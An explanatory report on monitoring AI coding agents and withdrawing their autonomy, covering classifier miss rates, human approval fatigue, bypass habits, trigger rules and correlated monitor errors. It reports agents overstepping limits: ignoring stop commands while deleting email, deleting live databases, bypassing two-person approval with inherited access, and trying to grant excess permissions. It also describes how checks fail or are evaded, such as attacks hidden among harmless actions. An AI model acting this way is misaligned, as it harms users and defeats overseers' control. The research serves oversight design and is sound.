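Both kinds of error fell together, which moving a trip point can't achieve. Most of the misses were therefore closer to an error in a plant's safety specification than to a failed sensor. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the scope stated, none of them attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Clear instructions therefore prevented the situations in which a check would need to act, as well as improving the response to them. However, the added sentences came from the answer key and were always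 complete and correct, while real users would have to write their own.

It's unclear whether auto mode has improved since the first test. In the original November runs, Claude Code missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, or 54%. This should be compared with the earlier 70%, because the new study counts only actions that reached the classifier. But 24 actions is a small sample, and the classifier is inconsistent. When given the same actions twice more, it missed 10 and then 16.

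Stronger models didn't solve the problem. In Codex, a more capable OpenAI model missed 82 of 84 actions, compared with 77 for the standard one. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to answer every time the second stage consulted it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134, a failure that the miss rate alone would not have shown.

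Even with the scope stated, the classifiers missed some out-of-scope actions, partly because they don't receive all the relevant information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in the output of an earlier command. When Yang and colleagues ran the same test procedure with several models, the monitors missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without that output and 4% with it. Anthropic and Qwen leave such output out to protect against hidden instructions, which makes this kind of mistake more likely. Codex's reviewer receives some of the output, but it sometimes identified an action as unauthorised and approved it anyway because the damage would be limited.

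### How users get round the prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% includes anyone who had ever done either, so the 25% comes closer to measuring how much work runs without checks.

The formula for a bypassed trip gives a rough estimate of how many harmful actions are missed when some users bypass the checks. If a quarter of harmful actions occur in bypass mode and the classifier misses 17% of the others, the overall miss rate is 0.75 × 0.17 + 0.25, or about 38%. Even with a perfect classifier, the miss rate would be 25%. The estimate assumes that harmful actions are equally common in both kinds of session and that all sessions outside bypass mode use auto mode. Some people who bypass the checks do so in an isolated environment,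 as Anthropic advises, where an agent can do less damage.

Permanent exceptions are less visible than bypass mode. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules covered every command that starts a Python program. Since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, such a rule permits almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with safeguards off.

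Users approve 97% of the prompts, so annoyance is a plausible motive for bypassing them. Most prompts probably interrupt harmless work, which makes them more like false trips than like the interlock that operators bypassed at Bayer. Auto mode is meant to interrupt people less so that fewer of them want to disable the checks. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for bypass mode since the change, so the effect on bypassing is unknown.

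Auto mode suspends the broadest exceptions, so the classifier checks those Python commands. The exceptions apply again when the user switches to another mode. A developer who switches from auto mode to approval mode to be more careful may therefore have less protection for Python commands, because neither the classifier nor a person will check them.

Users can also weaken the classifier's rules. According to Anthropic, a developer's personal exception can override some of the blocks the employer has added. A user who writes a new list of blocks discards all of that list's defaults unless the new list includes a marker for them. A company that wants a limit nobody can lift has to set it outside the classifier, as a fixed rule that denies the command in every mode.

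### Demoting one skill at a time

The coding agents' limits apply to everything an agent does in a session or turn. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes withdrawing autonomy from one skill at a time. An agent that starts making mistakes with invoices would lose its autonomy over invoices but could still schedule meetings on its own. Similarly, an offshore platform can shut down one process unit and leave the rest running.

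Each skill has one of four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent only observes. At the second, it writes drafts in isolation and a person reviews all of them. At the third, a person approves each output before it has any outside effect. At the highest, the agent works independently and a person steps in only for exceptions.

The main measure is the correction rate:

correction rate = outputs that a person had to correct / outputs in the window

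The system demotes a skill automatically when this rate passes a set limit, or when the agent faces requests too different from those it knows. Weber and Taneja don't propose a value for the limit. For example, if it were 10% and the window held 50 outputs, the sixth correction would demote the skill. They chose a rate so that an occasional mistake wouldn't move a skill up and down repeatedly.

Demotion is automatic. For an agent to regain a level, its correction rate must be below a limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the system has a validated way to score quality, enough outputs must also pass that test. A person must then authorise the promotion. This process is much stricter than the single approval that restores auto mode in Claude Code, and closer to a plant's restart procedure.

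One condition is that the correction rate must be lower than before, so an agent that has needed no corrections for several windows can't qualify. An exception for rates that are already very low would fix this.

The demotion rule is also untested. Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and had a language model score the answers. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. The pilot tested whether the system could notice and repair a drop in quality, but not whether demoting a skill at a given correction rate prevents harm or how often the rule would demote a skill that was working well.

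The correction rate is also hard to interpret because it falls both when the agent improves and when the reviewer stops looking carefully. At the highest level, where people see only the exceptions, many errors may never be corrected and so never be counted. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting test cases to check that reviewers are still paying attention, which amounts to a proof test of the reviewer.

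## Is returning an AI agent to human approval a safe state?

When a furnace trips, the fuel valve closes and the burners go out regardless of the operators' judgement. An AI agent in approval mode can't start anything new while it waits for an answer, but its next action runs as soon as a person accepts it. Approval mode is therefore only as safe as that person's judgement, and the largest test of such judgement so far gave poor results.

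### How often do people stop a dangerous command?

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They answered permission prompts while working on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

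The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On this test, switching an agent from auto mode back to approval mode replaces a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands with people who miss 86%. By comparison, an operator who stands in for a bypassed trip typically fails one time in ten. If both checks had been kept and either could block a command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. This is barely better than the classifier alone, because people stopped only six of the 116 commands it allowed.

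People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Part of the drop may come from differences between testers, since those who click fastest may also get through the most prompts.

The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, and they couldn't recognise, say, the name of their own company's live database. Developers might well do better on their own projects, but even if they stopped dangerous commands four times as often, they would still miss 46%. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

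The classifier's 89% figure also covers only clearly dangerous commands. Auto mode did far worse in Ji and colleagues' test, where the scope of the requests was often unclear. In those cases a developer may have information that the classifier lacks, such as whose job the agent is about to cancel, but the tester study didn't measure how much that information helps.

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The prompts described each action in plain words, and more than a third of the actions deserved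 a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Mistakes had no real consequences in either study.

### What do approvals in ordinary use show?

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that a rate this high means many people are clicking without reading. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't establish it. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly attentive reviewer who refused only harmful actions would approve 99.9%. The tester study is much better evidence of inattention, because every tester faced a command they should have refused. The figure for plans shows that users push back when they have something they can judge. However, people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as a clumsy design, so they might still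 overlook a dangerous step.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval and with auto mode from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the accounts had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 out of 10 or more, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode's rate was lower at every severity level.

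These are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing the two modes also depends on how often the safety systems flagged each one. If they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would appear in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then look slightly worse.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and anyone who follows that advice does some of the most dangerous work in approval mode. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but would be weak evidence on its own.

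### Does a rare interruption get more attention?

All of this concerns routine prompting. Reversion should be different because the person hears from the agent rarely, and only when a monitor has found something wrong. Someone who gets three prompts in 10,000 actions, as in OpenAI's illustration for Codex, has time to read them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same argument for sending reviewers only selected cases, but presents the benefit as a design claim, not a demonstrated result.

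An experiment with programmers suggests that the extra attention is real but short-lived. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code visibly failed the checks in some tasks, and passed them but contained a hidden defect in others. When a task with a hidden defect came directly after a visible failure, participants caught and fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they did so in only 1 of 11. The samples are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, though the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty.

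The participants were also poor judges of their own vigilance. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. If approvals work the same way, a person may properly examine the first prompt after an agent is returned to human approval, but probably not the twentieth.

Yan's experiment also tested whether fewer, better-chosen prompts help. For a second group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and left people to review the other ten, including all seven that overreached. This raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%. Yet this group approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people reviewed the prompts more closely. The prompts didn't recommend an answer, so adding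 a warning such as "a monitor has blocked this agent three times" might work better.

Reviewers can also miss real problems because they are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* concerns a known problem in cancer screening and security checks, where people miss more targets when targets are rare. For reversion, it therefore matters how many interruptions are real, as well as how many there are. If most prove false, people may come to treat them as routine. Better accuracy may not be enough to prevent this. In the driving experiment *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings in both the high-reliability and the low-reliability condition.

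*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 prompts and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. If the monitor sends this reviewer all 125 actions in a set, most of them difficult, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it sends only the 64% it scores as riskiest, the share falls to 42%. These results follow from the assumed fatigue, so they don't show how real people behave. The tester study suggests that the simulation overstates reviewers' reliability, since even fresh testers missed about 83%.

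The simulation also covers an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. With a monitor that sends most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. Reversion could create a similar weakness, because an attacker who can trigger a few blocks gets the next decision moved from the classifier to a person.

The person asked for approval usually has other work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks, such as tracking changes across files, as very or extremely demanding. Careful code review didn't carry over to approving actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with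 67% of the others. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to report looking less closely at approval requests, and a return to human approval would mostly interrupt these developers. The answers are self-reported and the sample wasn't random, but they give little reason to expect that a developer used to independent agents will review carefully when a prompt appears.

### What can the approver see?

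Even a careful reviewer can't recognize a danger that the approval prompt doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command that cleans up and rebuilds a software project. The same command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another. A separate file defines what "clean" means, so the text of the prompt doesn't show what the command will delete.

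A system called Caper runs each command in an isolated container after saving a snapshot. It then gives a language model a short report of what the command did, such as which files it deleted or whether it read a password file. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the snapshot. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of harmless tasks that looked identical from the outside.

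A person could receive the same kind of report, but it may not improve their decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly changed their accuracy.

### Where else could the agent stop?

Approval mode is only one of several states to which a trigger could bring an agent:

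| End state | What the agent can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval mode | Anything a person accepts | The person accepts a harmful action |
| Full stop | Nothing | The stop fails or comes too late |
| Read-only work | Investigate and make proposals | The agent leaks what it reads |
| Undoing recent changes | Continue from an earlier state | Effects elsewhere remain |
| Approval of a plan | Whatever the plan covers | The agent departs from the plan |

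A full stop is the closest equivalent to a plant trip, but a stop command sent as a chat message is just another instruction that the agent may not follow. In one of the 695 incidents analysed in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an alignment director at Meta sent repeated stop commands from her phone after her agent began deleting her email. The agent carried on, and more than 200 messages were gone by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. A dependable stop has to act on the process itself or cut off the agent's access, much as a safety system closes its own valve. It also has to come early, since a coding agent in another incident deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

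An agent limited to read-only work stays more useful, because it can still find out why the monitor blocked it and propose another way forward. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a coding platform that added a planning-only mode after its agent deleted a live database in 2025. The agent had been explicitly told not to change anything, so the limit has to be technical. Ordinary file permissions in agent products may not be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the rules for the agent's built-in file tools didn't cover shell commands that could do the same thing. A read-only agent also shouldn't be able to send data out, because leaked secrets made up 17% of the cases with actual damage or a demonstrated attack.

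An unattended Claude Code agent in approval mode is already close to this state because nobody is there to approve its actions, so approval mode may protect best when no one is supervising the agent.

Undoing recent changes can repair damage that the other end states leave in place, but it often fails if nobody prepared for it. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered their files, 40% involved permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and takes snapshots as the agent works. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted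 the user less.

A file system can't recall an email or a payment, though. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing a booking service, and then couldn't restore the person's place. Caper avoids this problem by cutting off the network while a command runs, so it can't run any task that needs to send something.

A person who approves a plan makes one decision instead of dozens. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Devin, a coding agent, among the products that work this way. A plan could also supply the monitor with a statement of permitted scope, which greatly reduced both kinds of error in Yang and colleagues' tests. Something still has to compare each action with the plan, and a step that looks harmless can hide the same danger as the clean-up command.

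On this evidence, a combination of measures is probably best. After a trip, the agent would switch to read-only mode, with its recent file changes still held back, and propose a plan that states its scope. Once a person accepted the plan, the agent could continue, with the classifier still checking every action. The studies tested these measures separately, so we can only guess how well they would work together.

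### What if the agent is halfway through a task?

Stopping an agent can do damage, just as stopping and restarting a plant can. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database. It copies the records, deletes the originals and then connects the company's website to the new database. Stopping it before the deletion does no harm, but stopping it just after leaves the website with no data, even though every step so far was correct.

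Wang and colleagues report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, decided to delete an environment and create it again, and a cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. Amazon normally required two people to approve such changes, but the agent had inherited an engineer's access and bypassed the rule. A monitor that allowed the deletion and then blocked the re-creation would have made things worse.

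Database engineers handle this problem by grouping changes into transactions, so that either all of the changes take effect or none do. Caper applies the idea to a single command and YoloFS to a whole batch of file changes. For longer jobs that reach outside one machine, the plan could mark the points where the agent can stop and leave everything working. After a trigger, the agent could continue to the next such point before stopping, unless the remaining steps were the danger.

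For some agents, waiting for approval is itself dangerous. Ghanem gives the example of a security agent that isolates a computer while an intruder is copying data from it. If the agent has to wait, the intruder may have the data before anyone answers. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define in advance a set of reversible actions that the agent may take at once, while other actions need approval or are unavailable. An agent returned to human approval could then keep its authority to take those reversible actions and lose the rest of its autonomy, much as a plant keeps its emergency cooling running after a trip.

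## How should a trigger that withdraws an AI agent's autonomy be set?

A person who takes over approvals may stop fewer harmful actions than the classifier did, so an unnecessary reversion can reduce safety as well as waste time. A good trigger leaves a well-behaved agent alone and quickly stops one that has gone wrong. Engineers can estimate how well a trigger does both from the monitor's error rates, much as they do for a plant trip. The estimates below are calculated from Anthropic's March 2026 figures for auto mode, which are measured rates of 0.4% for false blocks and 17% for missed actions. The calculations assume that errors are independent, which later measurements contradict.

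### How often do false blocks alone cause a reversion?

If an agent attempts nothing harmful but one in every 250 checked actions is wrongly blocked, it reaches Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks after about 5,000 checked actions (20 / 0.004). Its chance of reaching the limit is about one in 100 million within 1,000 actions and about even within 5,000. The limit therefore mainly affects long sessions, even if their individual actions are no riskier.

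Independent false blocks would almost never trigger Claude Code's other limit, three blocks in a row. The probability of three in succession is 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million per action.

A moving window is a compromise between these rules. It counts only the blocks among the most recent actions. If the limit is five blocks in the last 200 actions, a harmless agent averages 0.8 blocks per window and reaches the limit in about 0.14% of windows. Those windows cluster together because neighbouring windows share most of their actions, so there is only about one false reversion in 40,000 actions.

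All three results depend heavily on the false block rate:

| False block rate | Three in a row | Twenty in total | Five in the last 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 16 million actions | 5,000 actions | 40,000 actions |
| 2% | 130,000 | 1,000 | 350 |
| 20% | 155 | 100 | 25 |

Auto mode's false block rate was about 2% when requests stated their scope, and about 20% in Ji and colleagues' test, where requests often left it unstated. At 20%, every rule sends a harmless agent back to a person within a couple of hundred actions. Raising the limits would delay this, but it would also let a harmful agent run longer. Stating the scope more clearly would help both to avoid stopping harmless agents and to catch harmful ones.

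### What gets through before the trigger acts?

Suppose an agent tries three variants of a harmful command in a row. If the monitor has an 83% chance of blocking each one, it blocks all three 57% of the time (0.83³), and the agent reverts. In the other 43% of cases, at least one variant runs.

The rule works less well if harmless actions come between the harmful ones. In Codex, OpenAI resets the count of consecutive denials after any review that doesn't end in a denial. Suppose 5% of a faulty agent's actions are harmful and occur at random among its legitimate ones. The monitor then blocks 0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.004, or 4.5%, of its actions.

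| Rule | Actions before the faulty agent reverts | Harmful actions that run first |
|---|---|---|
| Three in a row | 11,000 | 96 |
| Twenty in total | 440 | 4 |
| Five in the last 200 | 110 | 1 |

The window stops this agent four times sooner than the total does, and it causes one-eighth as many false reversions. If an agent attempts something harmful only once in 500 actions, the total stops it sooner, after about 3,500 actions compared with roughly 10,000 for the window. But the total hardly distinguishes that agent from a completely harmless one, which it stops after 5,000 actions, because most of the twenty blocks counted against the harmful agent would be false.

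These results support combining a rule that catches immediate retries with a window that catches scattered attempts. Codex already combines the two, but its window requires ten denials in 50 reviews. An agent reaches that limit only if about a fifth of its reviewed actions are denied, so the window also works mainly against persistent attempts.

### Do several monitors work better than one?

A developer could let several monitors vote, as plants do with sensors. Assume that each monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and that the monitors err independently. If either of two monitors can block an action (1oo2), together they miss 0.17², or 2.9%, of harmful actions, but false blocks rise to 0.8%. If two of three monitors must agree to block an action (2oo3), they miss 7.7% of harmful actions, and false blocks fall to 0.005%. Under these assumptions, 2oo3 improves on a single monitor in both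 respects.

Shared mistakes take away much of this benefit. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two monitors with miss rates p₁ and p₂ both miss:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the monitors' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the monitors miss exactly the same actions.

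*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested language models on 560 agent actions that a monitor should have blocked. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. Across all six pairs of models, the median correlation between misses was 0.43 if a request for human review counted as a miss, and 0.34 if it counted as a catch.

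The next table applies a correlation of 0.43 to the monitors in the example. It treats 43% of each monitor's errors as common to all the monitors, as the beta factor does for sensors, and assumes the same share for false blocks.

| Arrangement | Missed, independent | Missed, shared errors | False blocks, independent | False blocks, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 17% | 17% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
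| 1oo2 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 2oo2 | 31% | 25% | 0.002% | 0.17% |
| 2oo3 | 7.7% | 12% | 0.005% | 0.17% |

A second monitor that can block on its own nearly halves the misses, so it may be worth adding. But however many similar monitors a developer adds, the miss rate can't fall below 7.3% (0.43 × 17%). For comparison, the beta factor of process sensors is about 15% in field data.

### How often do language models make the same mistake?

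Other studies, on different tasks, also find that models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

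effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such models would provide only about 2.6 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even weaker result for voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A 1oo15 monitor, which blocks an action if any of its 15 models objects, could in principle catch errors that only one model recognizes, but it would also block an action whenever any model objected wrongly.

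Ghanem explains that even when monitors are developed separately, their misses will coincide on cases that are difficult for all of them. Training on the same public data increases the overlap, and models from different companies often share such data. In Yang's tests, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek shared misses with models from Anthropic and OpenAI about as strongly as Anthropic's models did with one another.

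Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim. Their formula shows why. If two monitors each miss 17%, that reduction lowers joint misses only from 8.0% to 6.6%. Cutting each monitor's misses to 12% would lower joint misses to 5.2%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

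A different kind of check may help more than another language model. Yang also tested 174 fixed rules that match dangerous patterns in an action's text. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and one of the models missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

The rules had an advantage in this test because their developers had tuned them on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after failures on another. On the third set, which covered areas the rules weren't written for, they missed 53%. On a set of risky commands from another team, the overlap between the rules' misses and the models' misses was roughly midway between what independent misses would produce and complete overlap. An attacker who knows the rules can also write a command that matches none of them. Fixed rules are therefore useful alongside a model but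 can't replace one.

### Do an agent's mistakes come in clusters?

Errors can also depend on each other over time, which matters for any rule that counts them. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested whether an agent's past mistakes help predict its next one. They compared a model without a memory of past mistakes with a Hawkes model, the kind that seismologists use for aftershocks:

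error rate at time t = baseline rate + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Each past error, at time tᵢ, adds an amount φ to the expected rate, and this amount fades as time passes.

Their first dataset, AgentLogs, records coding agents at work on GitHub. The researchers marked two kinds of error: invalid actions, such as reading a file from the wrong location, and false claims about the project. They fitted the models to earlier sessions and tested them on 78 later ones, which contained 52 errors. Including the history improved predictions of when errors would occur by 10.0 nats, a unit of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). On average, the Hawkes model made the observed timing about 1.2 times as likely per error.

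The second dataset, ODCV-Bench, contains 950 runs of multi-step tasks in which agents face conflicting goals. The researchers found technical failures, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, in 270 of 9,017 decisions. Of these, 111 came after an earlier failure in the same run. History again improved the prediction, by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions.

There is reasonable evidence that errors cluster, but the effect is modest and the analysis exploratory. Only 23 of the 52 errors in the AgentLogs test followed another error in the same session. With an earlier, smaller test set, the 95% interval for the gain included zero. The errors may also cluster because some tasks are hard, not because one error leads to another. A trigger can use recent errors as a warning in either case, but correcting the first error prevents later ones only if the first helped cause them.

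Clustering can make a rule both more sensitive and more prone to false reversions. Suppose that after a false block, the agent retries the same legitimate step, and each retry has a 30% chance of being falsely blocked. Three false blocks in a row then happen once in about 2,800 actions (0.004 × 0.3 × 0.3) instead of once in 16 million. If a monitor that has blocked one harmful command has a 95% chance of blocking each retry, it stops all three attempts 75% of the time instead of 57%. The 30% and 95% are assumptions, so a developer should measure them before choosing a limit.

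### When should a person take over, and when hand back?

Yan and colleagues then built a simulation in which either a person directs the work with AI assistance or the AI works alone. A controller sets how carefully the person checks and how urgently to switch between the two modes. Its score increases with progress and is reduced by penalties for operation, checking, switching and instability.

A learned policy did better than either fixed arrangement. Starting with the AI in control, it scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 if the AI always stayed in control. Starting with the person in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 if the person never handed over. In one example, the policy favored a takeover more strongly after errors, and increasingly favored handing control back as error-free time passed. Without its fading memory of past errors, the policy scored −97.2 when the person started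 in control, which was worse than never handing over.

In the simulation, how long the person should keep control depended strongly on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, tripling the strength with which errors led to further errors raised the person's share of time in control from 0.9% to 74%. Raising the fixed penalty for human control from 75% to 125% of its normal value cut that share from 76% to 14%. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real product, so the simulation can't be used to set a limit for one.

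The simulation also assumes that the supervisor learns of every error immediately and that careful checking weakens the chain of errors. A developer who clicks through approval prompts may neither notice every error immediately nor check carefully. The simulated supervisor also takes over the work, which is a much stronger intervention than approval mode.

A simple version of fading memory could still serve as a trigger, with each block adding one point to a score that halves every 100 actions. With the error rates above, a harmless agent would average about 0.6 points and the agent with 5% harmful actions about 6.6, so a limit of four or five would separate them fairly well. A block's contribution to the score would shrink gradually instead of disappearing all at once after 200 actions, as it does with a fixed window.

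### Should one serious block be enough?

Counting all blocks equally ignores how much harm each action could have done. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 machine instances and lined up deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. When an action that serious is blocked, it would make little sense to wait for two more blocks before withdrawing the agent's autonomy.

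As with a plant's trip point, weaker evidence is enough to justify stopping an agent when a missed hazard would do more harm. Anthropic has graded harm on a scale from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (permanent damage to a whole company), though it used the scale to analyse sessions and not as a trigger. A developer could withdraw the agent's autonomy after one blocked action at level 7 or above, or after a set number of milder blocks within a window.

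Suppose one false block in 50 involves a severe action. A rule that reverts the agent after a single severe block would cause one false reversion in 12,500 actions, but it would also revert an agent on its first attempt at something severe 83% of the time. The rule's weakness is that a classifier that misunderstands what the user authorised may also misjudge the possible damage. Fixed categories, such as deleting a live database or sending out secrets, are therefore probably safer than a severity score from the same classifier.

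### How much autonomy should the trigger withdraw?

A trigger can withdraw part of an agent's autonomy and leave the rest. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the account. Taking away Claude's power to change access rights would have dealt with that problem and left it free to do other work.

Several recent designs restrict some of an agent's actions and leave it free to take others. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes an intervention called "Narrow", which lets the agent continue with fewer permissions. Every part of the system that checks permissions has to receive the change. An old password that still carries the former permissions would be like the switches without timers at Esso. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) attaches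 autonomy to skills, so a sales agent can assess new customers on its own but can only draft contract negotiations. Some actions, such as legal commitments, always need approval.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a paper on agents that repair computer networks, combines a trigger for each category of incident with one for the whole system. A calculation shows why both are useful. Suppose an agent's work falls into ten categories with 20 actions each, and five of its 200 actions are harmful. One rule withdraws the agent's autonomy in a category after three actions in that category are blocked, and the other withdraws all its autonomy after five actions are blocked in total.

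| Chance that the rule acts within 200 actions | Three blocks in one category | Five blocks in total |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful actions | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Five harmful actions, all in one category | 96% | 64% |
| Five harmful actions, each in a different category | 1% | 64% |

The category rule makes fewer errors of both types when the problem is confined to one kind of work, but it misses most problems that affect everything the agent does, which a corrupted instruction or a faulty model update could cause.

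*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating hospital discharges and similar work, uses other signals in addition to blocked actions. Near misses, slow responses and unusual patterns of agreement can lower the agent's level of autonomy and send the remaining tasks to people. More signals may give earlier warning, but each adds its own false alarms. If four independent signals each caused one false reversion in 10,000 actions, together they would cause about one in 2,500.

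Most of this work proposes designs and does not show that they reduce harm. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 sources on running networks and computer systems with AI. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change settings or act without supervision. It proposes that each level of autonomy have its own list of permitted tools, required checks, spending limits and duties to undo changes. Moving an agent down a level would then remove a defined set of powers.

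### What should restore autonomy?

It should be easier to withdraw an agent's autonomy than to restore it. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) requires no authorisation to reduce autonomy. In *The Agentic Company OS*, a controller may lower a skill's level, but only a person may raise it, and the system records every change. Process plants likewise make it easier to trip a process than to reset it.

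Someone should also find out why the trigger acted, because the remedy depends on the cause. Weber and Taneja separate three causes of falling quality. If the agent has got worse, the system goes back to an earlier version and people review it more often. If the user's way of working has changed, the agent needs new examples. If the standard of judgement has changed, the developer has to revise the scoring. False blocks could be added to this list, and their remedy is a clearer statement of scope or a better monitor.

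A period without errors is weak evidence that their cause has gone. An agent that attempts something harmful on average once in 1,000 actions has an 82% chance of completing 200 actions without doing so. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 actions without a harmful attempt, and people would have to notice any attempt that occurred. Yan and colleagues' policy returns control as the memory of past errors fades, but a false claim in an agent's working notes stays there until someone corrects it or starts the agent afresh.

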